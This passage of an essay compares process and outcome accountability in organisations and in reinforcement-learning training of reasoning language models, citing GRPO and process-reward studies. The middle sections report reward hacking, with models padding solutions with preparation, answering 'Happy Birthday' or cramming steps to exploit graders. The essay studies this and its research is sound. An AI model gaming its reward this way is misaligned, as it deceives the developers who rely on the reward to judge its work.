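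The evidence is mixed on whether having an audience makes people persist. In *Staying the course* (2021), observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had escalated their commitment, so persistence may improve a person's reputation. But people escalated equally often in public and in private. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, by contrast, people persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions, an effect the researchers had not predicted.

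A company that wants to stop funding failures may do better to decide in advance when it will stop. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested only accountability, so their results don't count against the minimum targets in the 1992 experiment. Those targets also have some independent support. Pala and colleagues describe a 1997 study of failing new products in which the most effective remedies were setting a stopping rule beforehand and separating the first decision from the later one. Better information did not help, because managers distorted it to justify carrying on.

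## When a visible process gets performed for the judge

In most of the experiments so far, people had about an hour and only a vague idea of what their evaluator wanted, so they had little chance to learn how to impress. An employee whose boss reviews her methods year after year has time to learn, and it is often easier to make her decisions look better than to improve them. Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled when people take the easier option and what an employer should do about it.

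### Effort goes where the measure is

Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill the basic skills that appear on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents' worry follows from a few simple assumptions.

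Suppose a school can measure how well students learn basic skills but not how well they learn to think, and that teachers have limited energy for both. In simplified notation, the best bonus for each unit of measured performance is

bonus = (*B* − *cH*) / (1 + *N*).

*B* is the value of one more unit of teaching basic skills, and *H* is the value of one more unit of teaching students to think. Each extra unit of teaching basic skills displaces *c* units of teaching students to think. *N* grows with the noise in the test and with the teacher's dislike of risk.

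If thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the numerator of the formula is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The formula then gives a negative bonus, which would pay teachers less when scores go up. Teachers could earn more by lowering scores on purpose, so the best bonus is zero. A more accurate test wouldn't change this, because noise affects only the denominator.

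Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful he is. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder takes no care, that he doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and that both tasks tire him equally. If he is paid a flat fee, he will divide his time however the owner asks. If he is also paid a bonus for finishing on time, however small, he will spend all his time on that and none on being careful. A real builder surely wouldn't give up all care for a dollar, but a thousand dollars might make him less careful.

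None of this favours process accountability over outcome accountability. Like a test score, which measures results, a checklist of good methods can pull effort away from whatever it leaves out. A doctor whose hospital scores her notes may write better notes and listen less to her patients.

### Reporting what the boss believes

Sometimes a boss can judge an employee's work only against her own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that employees then have a reason to agree with their supervisors even if nobody wants flattery. In the basic set-up, as the blog post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss pays an employee to investigate some number she wants to know. She has only her own rough estimate to compare the report with, so she rewards the employee for coming close to it.

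Suppose an engineer concludes that a project will take 20 weeks. If she has no idea what her boss thinks, her best guess of the boss's estimate is also 20, so she reports 20 and has every reason to investigate carefully. Now suppose she hears a remark suggesting that the boss has 12 weeks in mind. Let the error variance (the average squared error) be 1 for her own estimate, 2 for the boss's, and 1 for the remark as a guide to what the boss thinks. The boss's opinion is some evidence about the project, so an honest engineer should move a little towards it:

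honest estimate = 20 − 8 × 1/4 = 18 weeks.

But her best guess of what the boss believes is lower:

best guess of the boss's estimate = 20 − 8 × 3/4 = 14 weeks.

Her pay depends on agreeing with her boss, so she reports 14. Listening to her boss is sensible, but she also copies the boss's mistakes. This resembles Tetlock's acceptability heuristic, although the engineer is maximising her pay and may have to think hard to do it.

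Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay, because an employee who gains nothing by agreeing has no reason to slant her report. But she also has less reason to investigate. This trade-off may be avoidable, since Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make an employee both work hard and report honestly. However, when Prendergast (1999) surveyed the field in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, she found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that employers design contracts as the theory predicts.

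A large experiment supports the idea that people tailor their work to an evaluator when they know who it is. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2022) reports the experiment, which researchers ran with two provincial governments in China on 3,785 civil servants in 788 townships. Each civil servant had two supervisors, and the researchers picked one at random to be the evaluator. They told some civil servants at the start of the evaluation cycle which supervisor it was, and the rest only at the end.

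*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* reports that Chinese civil servants who knew which supervisor would evaluate them shifted effort towards tasks that supervisor cared about and could see. Keeping the evaluator's identity secret reduced this shift and improved their work. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, people also thought in more complex ways when they didn't know their audience's views. The Chinese result is more useful to an employer because it comes from real jobs and shows that the work itself improved.

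### Watching the choice or watching the result

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) models experts who want to appear able to their employer. Seeing how the experts' choices turn out helps the employer, but seeing the choices themselves can lead experts to ignore what they know.

His simplest example can be told as a story about a fund manager deciding whether to buy a share. Buying is the right choice half of the time. A good manager always has a hunch to buy when buying is right, but when it's wrong, her hunch is a coin flip. A bad manager's hunch is always a coin flip. Half of managers are good, but nobody knows which, including the managers. A manager who follows her hunches will be right 5/8 of the time on average.

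If managers follow their hunches and the client sees both the choice and the result, the client should estimate the chance that a manager is good as follows.

| | Buying was right | Buying was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager didn't buy | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying never makes a manager look worse than not buying, and it makes her look much better if the share does well. So a manager whose hunch is not to buy will buy anyway. Once every manager buys, they are right only half the time, and the client can't tell good managers from bad ones.

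Now suppose the client sees only whether the choice was right. The chance that the manager is good rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. The manager can't gain by looking like a buyer, so she follows her hunch and is right 5/8 of the time, which leaves the client better off than when the client saw more.

The example depends on good managers being much better at spotting bargains than at spotting bad buys. If good managers mistook bad buys for bargains no more than a quarter of the time, instead of half, managers could follow their hunches even with the client watching. The client would then benefit from seeing the choice, because it would be easier to tell which managers were good.

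Prat mentions some suggestive evidence from pension funds, which seem to have earned less on shares than mutual funds even though professional investors monitor them closely. Pension investors talk to managers about their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the model, but the two kinds of funds differ in other ways.

Prat's model also differs from ordinary process accountability in that the client sees what the manager chose but not her reasons. A manager who had to explain her choice might find it harder to buy against her own hunch, unless she could give equally convincing reasons either way.

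Prat also found that only the fear of visible failure deters this kind of conformity, so watching choices becomes more dangerous as results become harder to see. That is awkward for supporters of process accountability, who usually recommend it because results are hard to see or depend on luck.

### A worked model of deliberation and presentation

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how these considerations trade off. It develops a point from a footnote by Holmstrom and Milgrom that when people can manipulate a measure, the best incentive balances the waste from manipulation against the real work the incentive encourages.

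An employee chooses an amount of real deliberation, *q*, and an amount of presentation, *s*. They cost her *q*²/2 and *s*²/2 in effort. The result of her work is *q* plus noise. Her boss also rates her process, but the rating responds to both deliberation and presentation:

rating = *aq* + *bs*.

The boss puts weight *w* on the result and 1 − *w* on the rating. An extra unit of deliberation therefore earns the employee *w* + (1 − *w*)*a*, and she keeps deliberating until the effort of one more unit costs her as much as it earns. The same reasoning applies to presentation, so she chooses

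*q* = *w* + (1 − *w*)*a* and *s* = (1 − *w*)*b*.

Only deliberation has any value. Judging her on results has a cost of its own, *kw*²/2, because people want compensation for bearing luck, and *k* is larger when results are noisier. Subtracting all the costs from the value of deliberation gives

total value = *q* − *q*²/2 − *s*²/2 − *kw*²/2 = ½ − *D*(1 − *w*)²/2 − *kw*²/2, where *D* = (1 − *a*)² + *b*².

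*D* measures how badly the rating misdirects effort. It is large if the rating gives too little credit for deliberation or too much for presentation. The best weight on results is

*w* = *D* / (*D* + *k*).

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6. Then *D* is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. The table shows what happens as results get noisier and the boss adjusts the weight to match.

| Cost of noise, *k* | Best weight on results, *w* | Deliberation, *q* | Presentation, *s* | Process rating |
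|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The boss should reward the process when results are noisy and the rating is hard to raise through presentation. If *b* fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in the middle row, the best weight on results would fall from a half to a sixth. When results are noisy and the rating is also easy to raise through presentation, no weight works well. A flat wage may then be best, if the employee cares enough about the job to do some of it anyway.

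The process rating rises down the table while deliberation falls, so a boss who tracked only the ratings would think her staff's reasoning was improving. Presentation also quadruples from the top row to the bottom. Employees therefore perform most for the judge in exactly the conditions where it makes sense to judge the process, much as Prat's result would suggest.

The model's most important omission is learning. Employees may learn what impresses the boss, which raises *b*, while a boss who compares old ratings with later results may get better at spotting empty presentation, which lowers it. A language model in training and its grader can both learn in the same way. Employees judged on results may also learn from those results how to deliberate better, as some of the forecasters in the tournament may have done.

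The model assumes that ratings contain no noise, although real supervisors can be moody and inconsistent. It also assumes that presentation is pure waste, but the tournament's forecasters wrote more persuasive comments when judged on process, and readers benefited. Finally, it assumes that deliberation and presentation don't compete for the same hours. If they did, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder, the employee would put all her effort into whichever was rewarded more. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.8, she would stop deliberating once the weight on results fell below a third.

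### Gaming in organisations

The clearest documented cases of gaming involve results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods to customers and by paying for services in advance, both at a cost to the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

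People can also avoid being judged on results by making their predictions too vague to check. Tetlock and Mellers write in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that most American intelligence estimates relied on words such as "likely" and "possible" instead of numbers. Readers take such words to mean very different probabilities, and an agency can later claim to have been right almost whatever happens. Tetlock and Mellers see this vagueness as a sensible defence against politicians who blame agencies for failing to predict unpredictable events.

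A vague estimate may even look like good process. In 2007 the US Director of National Intelligence issued eight standards for analysts' work, including describing how reliable the sources are, expressing uncertainty properly and considering alternatives. Only the last standard requires accurate judgements, and it allows for gaps in the available information. An analyst who writes that a coup is "possible" has expressed uncertainty, and nobody can show she was wrong.

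Good evidence that people follow process rules only for show is harder to find, and the accounts here mostly describe what critics suspect. Tetlock and Mellers report a worry that process accountability can turn into a "Potemkin-village" facade, with analysts spending their mental effort on convincing superiors that they are rigorous. They also cite sociologists who argue that organisations under constant attack create offices that display a commitment to shared values and do little else. Patil and colleagues use the term "cosmetic compliance" for the fear that personnel officers will only pretend to follow equal-opportunity rules, or school administrators to use the best teaching methods.

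Investment funds are a more concrete example. When Prat was writing, American mutual funds had to disclose their holdings every six months, and a fund could rearrange them just before the disclosure and change them back afterwards. This is common enough to have a name, "window dressing". There are few documented cases of faked deliberation, perhaps because it leaves fewer traces than a shipment with the wrong date, or because people fake it less often than critics think.

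Many managers assume that results are harder to game than process, despite cases like Heinz. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which managers preferred outcome accountability for people they didn't trust. Evidence of gaming did little to make liberals and conservatives agree. When the researchers presented a scenario in which teachers judged on test scores had found sneaky ways to adjust them, liberals tended to blame the system and wanted to judge teachers on process instead. Conservatives tended to blame the teachers and wanted to judge them more strictly on results. When the cheats were corporate personnel managers with targets for promoting minorities, the two sides swapped positions.

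This distrust may affect how people behave. In many experiments, participants under process accountability expected an interview about their thinking, which may have felt like a sign of respect, while some of those judged on results were only offered money. Patil and colleagues suggest this could explain part of the advantage of process accountability in the laboratory. In other research, close monitoring that signaled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. Patil and colleagues therefore hypothesize that employees will put less effort into appearances if their boss explains whom a procedure helps and listens to their objections.

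Combining the two kinds of accountability seems an obvious compromise, and it always is one in the worked model. In the middle row, judging only results or only process gives a total value of 0.3, while an even split gives 0.4. Some banks similarly reward traders for their returns but limit the risks they may take. A trader who makes "too much money" by breaking the limits can lose her job. However, Patil and colleagues warn that hybrids often go wrong. For example, when teams reward people for both individual and collective performance, members may concentrate on one goal and neglect the other. The employee in the model never does this, so the model probably overstates how well hybrids work.

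An organisation that rates its employees' reasoning can check whether the ratings predict accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers proposed in 2011 that intelligence agencies test whether analysts with high process ratings go on to make more accurate judgements. The agencies had assumed so for years and had a huge number of ratings, but the analysts' forecasts were too vague to score. Tetlock and Mellers suspected that supervisors might give higher ratings to analysts they agreed with, as Prendergast's engineer expects. Even a strong correlation between ratings and accuracy might not last, because analysts may learn to produce what earns a good rating without the thinking that used to go with it.

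## How the two kinds of reward train a reasoning model

When the rewards used to train a language model change, the first part of the effect is known exactly because the training program follows a formula, whereas an employer who changes what she rewards can only guess how her staff will respond.

### One training step

A popular training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The program compares each solution's reward with the average for the whole group of attempts at the same problem. The difference, in units of the group's spread, is the solution's advantage:

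advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model tries the café problem four times, and only one attempt gives the right answer, 34 eggs. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempt | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 36 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | −0.58 |

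A model writes text in small pieces called tokens. The program then makes every token in the first attempt more likely to follow the text before it, and how strongly it does this depends on the attempt's advantage of 1.73. It makes every token in the other three attempts less likely.

If three of the four attempts had been right, each of the three would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes therefore count for more than common ones. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a version of the method that discards such groups. On hard problems, these can be most of the groups. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of 16 about 85% of the time.

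The program also limits how much a single update can change the model. With a limit of 20%, for example, if a token had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% earns no extra credit. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Each update is small, so training takes many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

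### Giving each step its own credit

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO. A grader scores every step of every solution in a group, and the program adjusts each score by subtracting the group's average step score and dividing by the standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores from its own step to the end of the solution, since a token can't affect the steps before it.

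The two café solutions, treated as a group, illustrate the difference. Solution A, whose two mistakes cancel, has step scores of 0, 0 and 1, and Solution B, which goes wrong only in the last step, has 1, 1 and 0.

| | A, outcome reward | A, step scores | B, outcome reward | B, step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Step 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

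With step scores, training discourages "5 × 12 = 62" and encourages "5 × 12 = 60", the reverse of what the outcome reward does. In B, it discourages only the incorrect subtraction. But the middle steps get no credit or blame, because in each solution the last step's score cancels out the middle one's. B's correct "60 − 6 = 54" is therefore treated the same as A's false "62 − 6 = 54". Step scores assign credit more accurately than the outcome reward, but a step can still gain or lose credit because of the steps after it.

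### Why sums invite padding

As in the egg problem, summing step scores rewards padding, because any step that scores above average raises the total. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a process reward model that had learned from human judgements. When they summed its scores, training collapsed by its 25th step. By step 80, the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The model had learned to describe how it would approach a problem, which the reward model scored highly, and to leave out the solution.

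Cheng and colleagues print a nine-step solution from this training. The first three steps are preparation and get advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The other six do the actual work, and all get negative advantages. Cheng and colleagues present the low-scoring steps as mistakes, but the solution ends with the correct answer, 6 − 5*i*, so the grader probably scored at least some of them too low. A model trained this way learns to favor preparation over working on the problem.

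Their remedy is to score a solution by its worst step:

R(minimum) = the smallest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ.

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice, training uses a smooth approximation that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. An extra step can't raise the minimum and may lower it, so padding a solution no longer increases the reward.

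This delayed the gaming but did not end it. At around training step 270, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The grader scored each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless remark a good score even though no solution followed. With a different way of calculating the group average, the model put its whole solution into one very long step. Both tricks make sense when a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step, because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a low score.

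An answer key for one problem in ten was enough to prevent this. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Outcome only | Process only | Process, plus some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The combination did best every time, though its lead in the bottom row comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23. Process rewards alone did about as well as outcome rewards alone, in only about 30% as many training steps. But these scores come from the best version saved during training, so the process-only column excludes results from after the model started writing "Happy Birthday".

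### Where step scores come from

The most direct way to build a process reward model is to pay people to judge steps. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 judgements on 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea. To get more from each judgement, they mostly chose solutions that their current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the grader must have misjudged at least one step. They estimated that this made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

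Human labels are expensive, and they cover only the kinds of solution that people were shown, while a model in training soon writes other kinds. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake, so their grader had little chance to learn what a good recovery looks like. Cheng and colleagues trained their grader on the same labels and found that it couldn't recognise endless repetition as a fault, because the labelled solutions contained no examples of it.

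The cheaper method needs only an answer key. To score a step, a program has a model finish the solution from that point several times and counts how often it gets the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This still takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 completions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that the score also measures something slightly different from correctness. A model may write "5 × 12 = 62", notice the mistake and still reach the right answer, so the false step gets a good score. A correct step can get a poor score if the model that continues from it is too weak to finish the solution.

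These errors seem to matter. ProcessBench is a test in which a grader must find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none. Fan and colleagues list a score of 56.5 out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels and 28.9 for one trained on labels from continuations. The graders' training data differed in more than the kind of label, so the gap may overstate the effect of the labels. Fan and colleagues also trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on labels from continuations. It scored 61.7 after that training and 63.8 without it, when simply asked to check the solutions.

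In their own method, a model reasoned about a solution, labeled each step, and then gave a verdict on whether the whole solution was correct. Its step labels improved even though they rewarded it only for the verdict, and the best version scored 85.2, up from 60.3. Checking the steps helps a model reach the right verdict, so training on verdicts also improved the checking. The gain was much smaller on tasks in which a model acts over several turns, such as using tools to help a customer, where the best version's accuracy at finding the first mistake rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues' mathematical analysis predicts a weaker effect when good steps and good results are less closely linked.

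A developer who has success rates from continuations must still decide how to turn them into rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that rewarding the success rate can train a model towards the wrong behaviour, whereas rewarding the change does not. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a good first step raises this to 75%, and the second step completes a correct solution. If the model pads the solution with a useless step in between, the chance stays at 75%, so that step gets a reward of 0.75 when the success rate is rewarded and zero when the change is.

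| Reward | Without the useless step | With the useless step |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of success rates | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Sum of changes | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

The changes in the chance of a right answer always add up to the final result minus the starting chance, however many steps the model takes. So this process reward favours the same solutions as an outcome reward, but spreads the credit differently across the steps. It also does not penalise a false step that makes the right answer more likely.

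### From Uesato to DeepSeek-R1

Uesato and colleagues made the first careful comparison in 2022, on school arithmetic. As Lightman and colleagues summarise it, process and outcome supervision led to about the same final accuracy. Process supervision reduced the number of right answers reached through wrong reasoning, but accuracy alone gave little reason to pay for step labels.

In the same year Ought, which was building the research assistant Elicit, gave other reasons for developers to supervise process. For long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, the results come too late or never, so there is nothing to train on. Where results do exist, it may be easier for a sufficiently capable system to tamper with the measurement than to do the job. Ought also worried about lock-in. Once a system's parts have adapted to one overall score, nobody can tell what each part does,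 which makes it hard to go back to supervising process.

Ought wanted to go further than scoring a chain of thought, by splitting a task into small parts that make sense on their own and training each part on human examples and feedback. In a review of medical studies, one part might check whether a study was a randomised trial and another whether it was likely to be biased. A process reward model trained on successful continuations would not meet this standard, because it learns which steps are good from whether they lead to correct answers. That training also requires an answer key, so it can't be used for a thirty-year forecast, whose outcome isn't known yet.

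One objection to supervising process is that developers want systems that work, and Ought admitted that end-to-end training will almost always do better on any single measure. A commenter on Ought's post asked why anyone running such a system would resist the pressure to train it end to end. Ought hoped that good tools for supervising process would reduce that pressure, but noted that in vision and language, systems trained on outcomes had already beaten more structured ones.

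Lightman and colleagues' 2023 results seemed to favour process rewards over outcome rewards. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a grader picked the best. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process grader's pick out of 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The process grader was trained on far fewer solutions, although people had labelled them in much more detail.

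However, using a grader to choose among finished solutions is much safer than training on its scores. Choosing doesn't change the model that writes the solutions, so a flaw in the grader matters only if one of the solutions happens to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, such a solution gets a high score, and the model then writes more like it. Even choosing can go wrong if there are enough candidates. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, built for mathematics, to pick solutions to data-analysis problems. Its picks were right 31.3% of the time with 8 candidates, but only 29.1% with 16.

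In 2025, DeepSeek instead trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, without judging the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. One motive for this method, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, was the suspicion that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. This is similar to the complaint that process accountability makes people stick to the approved method.

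DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and given them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a model which scores steps leads to reward hacking and needs repeated retraining. Reward hacking and retraining are also drawbacks of trained graders that score only answers, and DeepSeek used neither kind of grader for reasoning problems. It objected more to graders that a model can exploit than to judging the process.

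R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards can be enough to produce a strong reasoning model. It doesn't show that they work better than process rewards, because DeepSeek did not publish a matching model trained on good step scores. DeepSeek also didn't rely only on outcome rewards for R1, its finished product. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate. R1's training also included a safety grader that evaluated the chain of thought along with the answer.

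### A theorem about learning from totals

One might expect step scores to save a great deal of data, since a single score at the end says nothing about which of fifty steps went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* implies that the saving may be modest. A learner that sees only total scores can work out approximate step scores by finding a scoring rule whose totals fit the data, and then train on those. With *n* solutions of *H* steps each, the error this adds is at most about

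*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* / *n*),

leaving out a factor for how many scoring rules the learner considers. Halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and doubling the number of steps takes up to eight times as many. That is a real cost, but it grows far more slowly than the number of possible solutions.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The learner has a fixed collection of solutions and doesn't write new ones as it improves.
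- The total score is the sum of the true step scores, and the true scoring rule is one of those the learner considers.
- The collection covers the steps that the trained model will want to take. *C* measures how much more often the trained model takes a step than the collection does, in the worst case.

The last condition is hard for language models to meet. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, the solutions in the collection choose at random, and the trained model always picks the first option. At each step, the trained model picks that option twice as often as the collection does, so *C* is 2. Its complete solution is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common as in the collection. The theorem's guarantee depends on the 2 rather than the 1,024, but this assumes that the situation at step ten doesn't depend on the whole path that led there. When a language model writes text, the situation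 is everything it has written so far, so *C* is 1,024 as well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note this problem when they discuss a related training method. It makes learning from a fixed collection harder with step scores too, so the theorem is no reason to think that outcome rewards need little data to train language models.

The condition about sums matters even more for the comparison with accountability. Under an answer key, Solution A gets full marks although two of its three steps are wrong, so its mark is not the sum of the steps' correctness. The theorem compares a more detailed and a less detailed report of the same score, whereas people who argue about process and outcome accountability usually disagree about what deserves a good score.

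### Two comparisons from 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, published in July 2026, tested the two kinds of reward on a very small model with half a billion parameters. The researchers trained it with GRPO on school arithmetic, with five attempts per problem, and varied only the reward.

| Weight on process | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 57.40% |
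| 10% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 53.75% |

Process rewards beat outcome rewards by ten percentage points in accuracy, far more than chance variation in the test questions could explain. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy varies between training runs. A small amount of process reward also led to lower accuracy than none. The researchers suspect that the two reward signals conflicted. Another possible explanation is that runs with the same reward can differ by several points, which would also make the ten-point gap less certain.

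The process reward in this study was unusually good. A program compared the model's steps with the calculations in a worked solution, so there was no trained grader to exploit. The last calculation in a worked solution normally gives the answer, so the process reward partly checked the answer too. But the model could lose marks for solving a problem correctly by a different route. The researchers also penalised solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the worked one. Even so, on a sample of 45 problems, the process-trained model's solutions differed from the worked ones by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-trained model. Averaging the step scores still rewards some padding, because adding easy correct steps reduces the effect of bad ones on the average.

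In an April 2026 study, Qiu and colleagues compared rewards on data analysis, a task closer to real work because the model writes code, sees what happens and tries again. Existing process reward models were bad at judging this. They often failed to detect code that ran without an error message but did the wrong thing, such as drawing a map without the 5.5-kilometre risk zone it was supposed to show. They also gave low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and then looking up the right one.

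Qiu and colleagues therefore built a grader that can run code itself to check a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to a mistake that ruins the analysis, and 0.5 to one that the model can learn from and fix. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward:

reward = ½ × outcome + ½ × average step score.

The model scored 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench, beating a model trained on outcomes alone on both. With outcome rewards alone, the model's attempts grew more alike and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, whereas with step scores its attempts stayed more varied and its reward kept rising. This goes against DeepSeek's suspicion that judging the process narrows exploration, perhaps because this grader gives partial credit for useful failures.

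This is a hybrid reward weighted towards results, although Qiu and colleagues call it process supervision. When the grader's score for the last step disagrees with the actual result, they replace that score with the result. In a five-step analysis, the result therefore determines 60% of the reward. The study is good evidence for adding step scores to an outcome reward, but it provides no evidence about using step scores alone.

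### How far small-model results generalise

In Cheng and colleagues' results, process rewards had a slight advantage on the two 7-billion-parameter models and none on the smaller one. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that only small models need help with their steps. The ten-point gap in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* may therefore come more from its exact step-by-step key than from the size of its model. Few developers have such a key for problems harder than school arithmetic.

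Group comparisons probably work the same way in larger models. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, it learns nothing from an outcome reward, but step scores can still distinguish its better failures from its worse ones. This depends on how hard the problem is for the model, so a very large model working on research mathematics may be in the same position as a tiny one working on school arithmetic. Unfortunately, steps are also hardest to judge on those problems.

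The danger of a flawed grader may well grow with the model, since a more capable model can find more ways to exploit the grader's errors. Graders are improving too, and DeepSeek's experience with them predates Fan and colleagues' results. But a score of 85 on ProcessBench is measured on solutions that nobody wrote to exploit the grader, whereas training would push a model towards whatever the grader still gets wrong. None of these experiments trained a large model with a modern grader and compared it with an otherwise identical model rewarded for its answers, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much a leading developer would gain or lose by rewarding steps.

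## When rewarding reasoning makes it sounder

Most of the experiments on process rewards described so far measured how many answers were correct. Developers may also want sound reasoning, meaning reasoning whose steps are valid and support the answer, because people will want to check it or learn from it. Training can improve one without the other. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, 40 of them through sound reasoning. If training raises the number of correct answers to 70 but only 40 still come from sound reasoning, the model is more accurate but its reasoning is no sounder. If the model still gets 50 answers right after training, but now reaches all of them through sound reasoning, its score on a benchmark that counts correct answers will stay the same.

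### Measuring soundness

The easiest way to measure soundness is to have a program check the steps it can, such as arithmetic. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 arithmetic errors a program flagged. But a program that checks only arithmetic would accept "5 + 12 = 17" as a step in the egg problem, even though adding boxes to eggs makes no sense.

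A language model can check whether a step makes sense, but less reliably. In the same benchmark, only 7 of the 15 steps that a model flagged in solutions with correct answers were wrong. Even together, the model and the arithmetic check found only 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions.

Model graders also rely heavily on the answer key if they have one. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in their physics solutions. Telling the models the correct answer helped them catch 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but didn't help them catch flawed reasoning behind a correct one. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. Even when a model had earlier found the exact mistake without a key, it now passed the solution 55% of the time. A grader like this mostly checks the answer, so a process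 reward based on it would add less than it seems to.

Human experts can follow the argument itself, but they often disagree. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on where the first one was. The result also depends on what counts as unsound. Of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and an error somewhere, 8 had the error in a passage that was exploratory or that the model corrected, and 14 in a side remark or a calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only 2 rested on a bad argument. In one of these, the model correctly answered that attaching a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency, but its argument was about the amplitude. If only bad arguments count as unsound, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning falls from one in six to about 1%.

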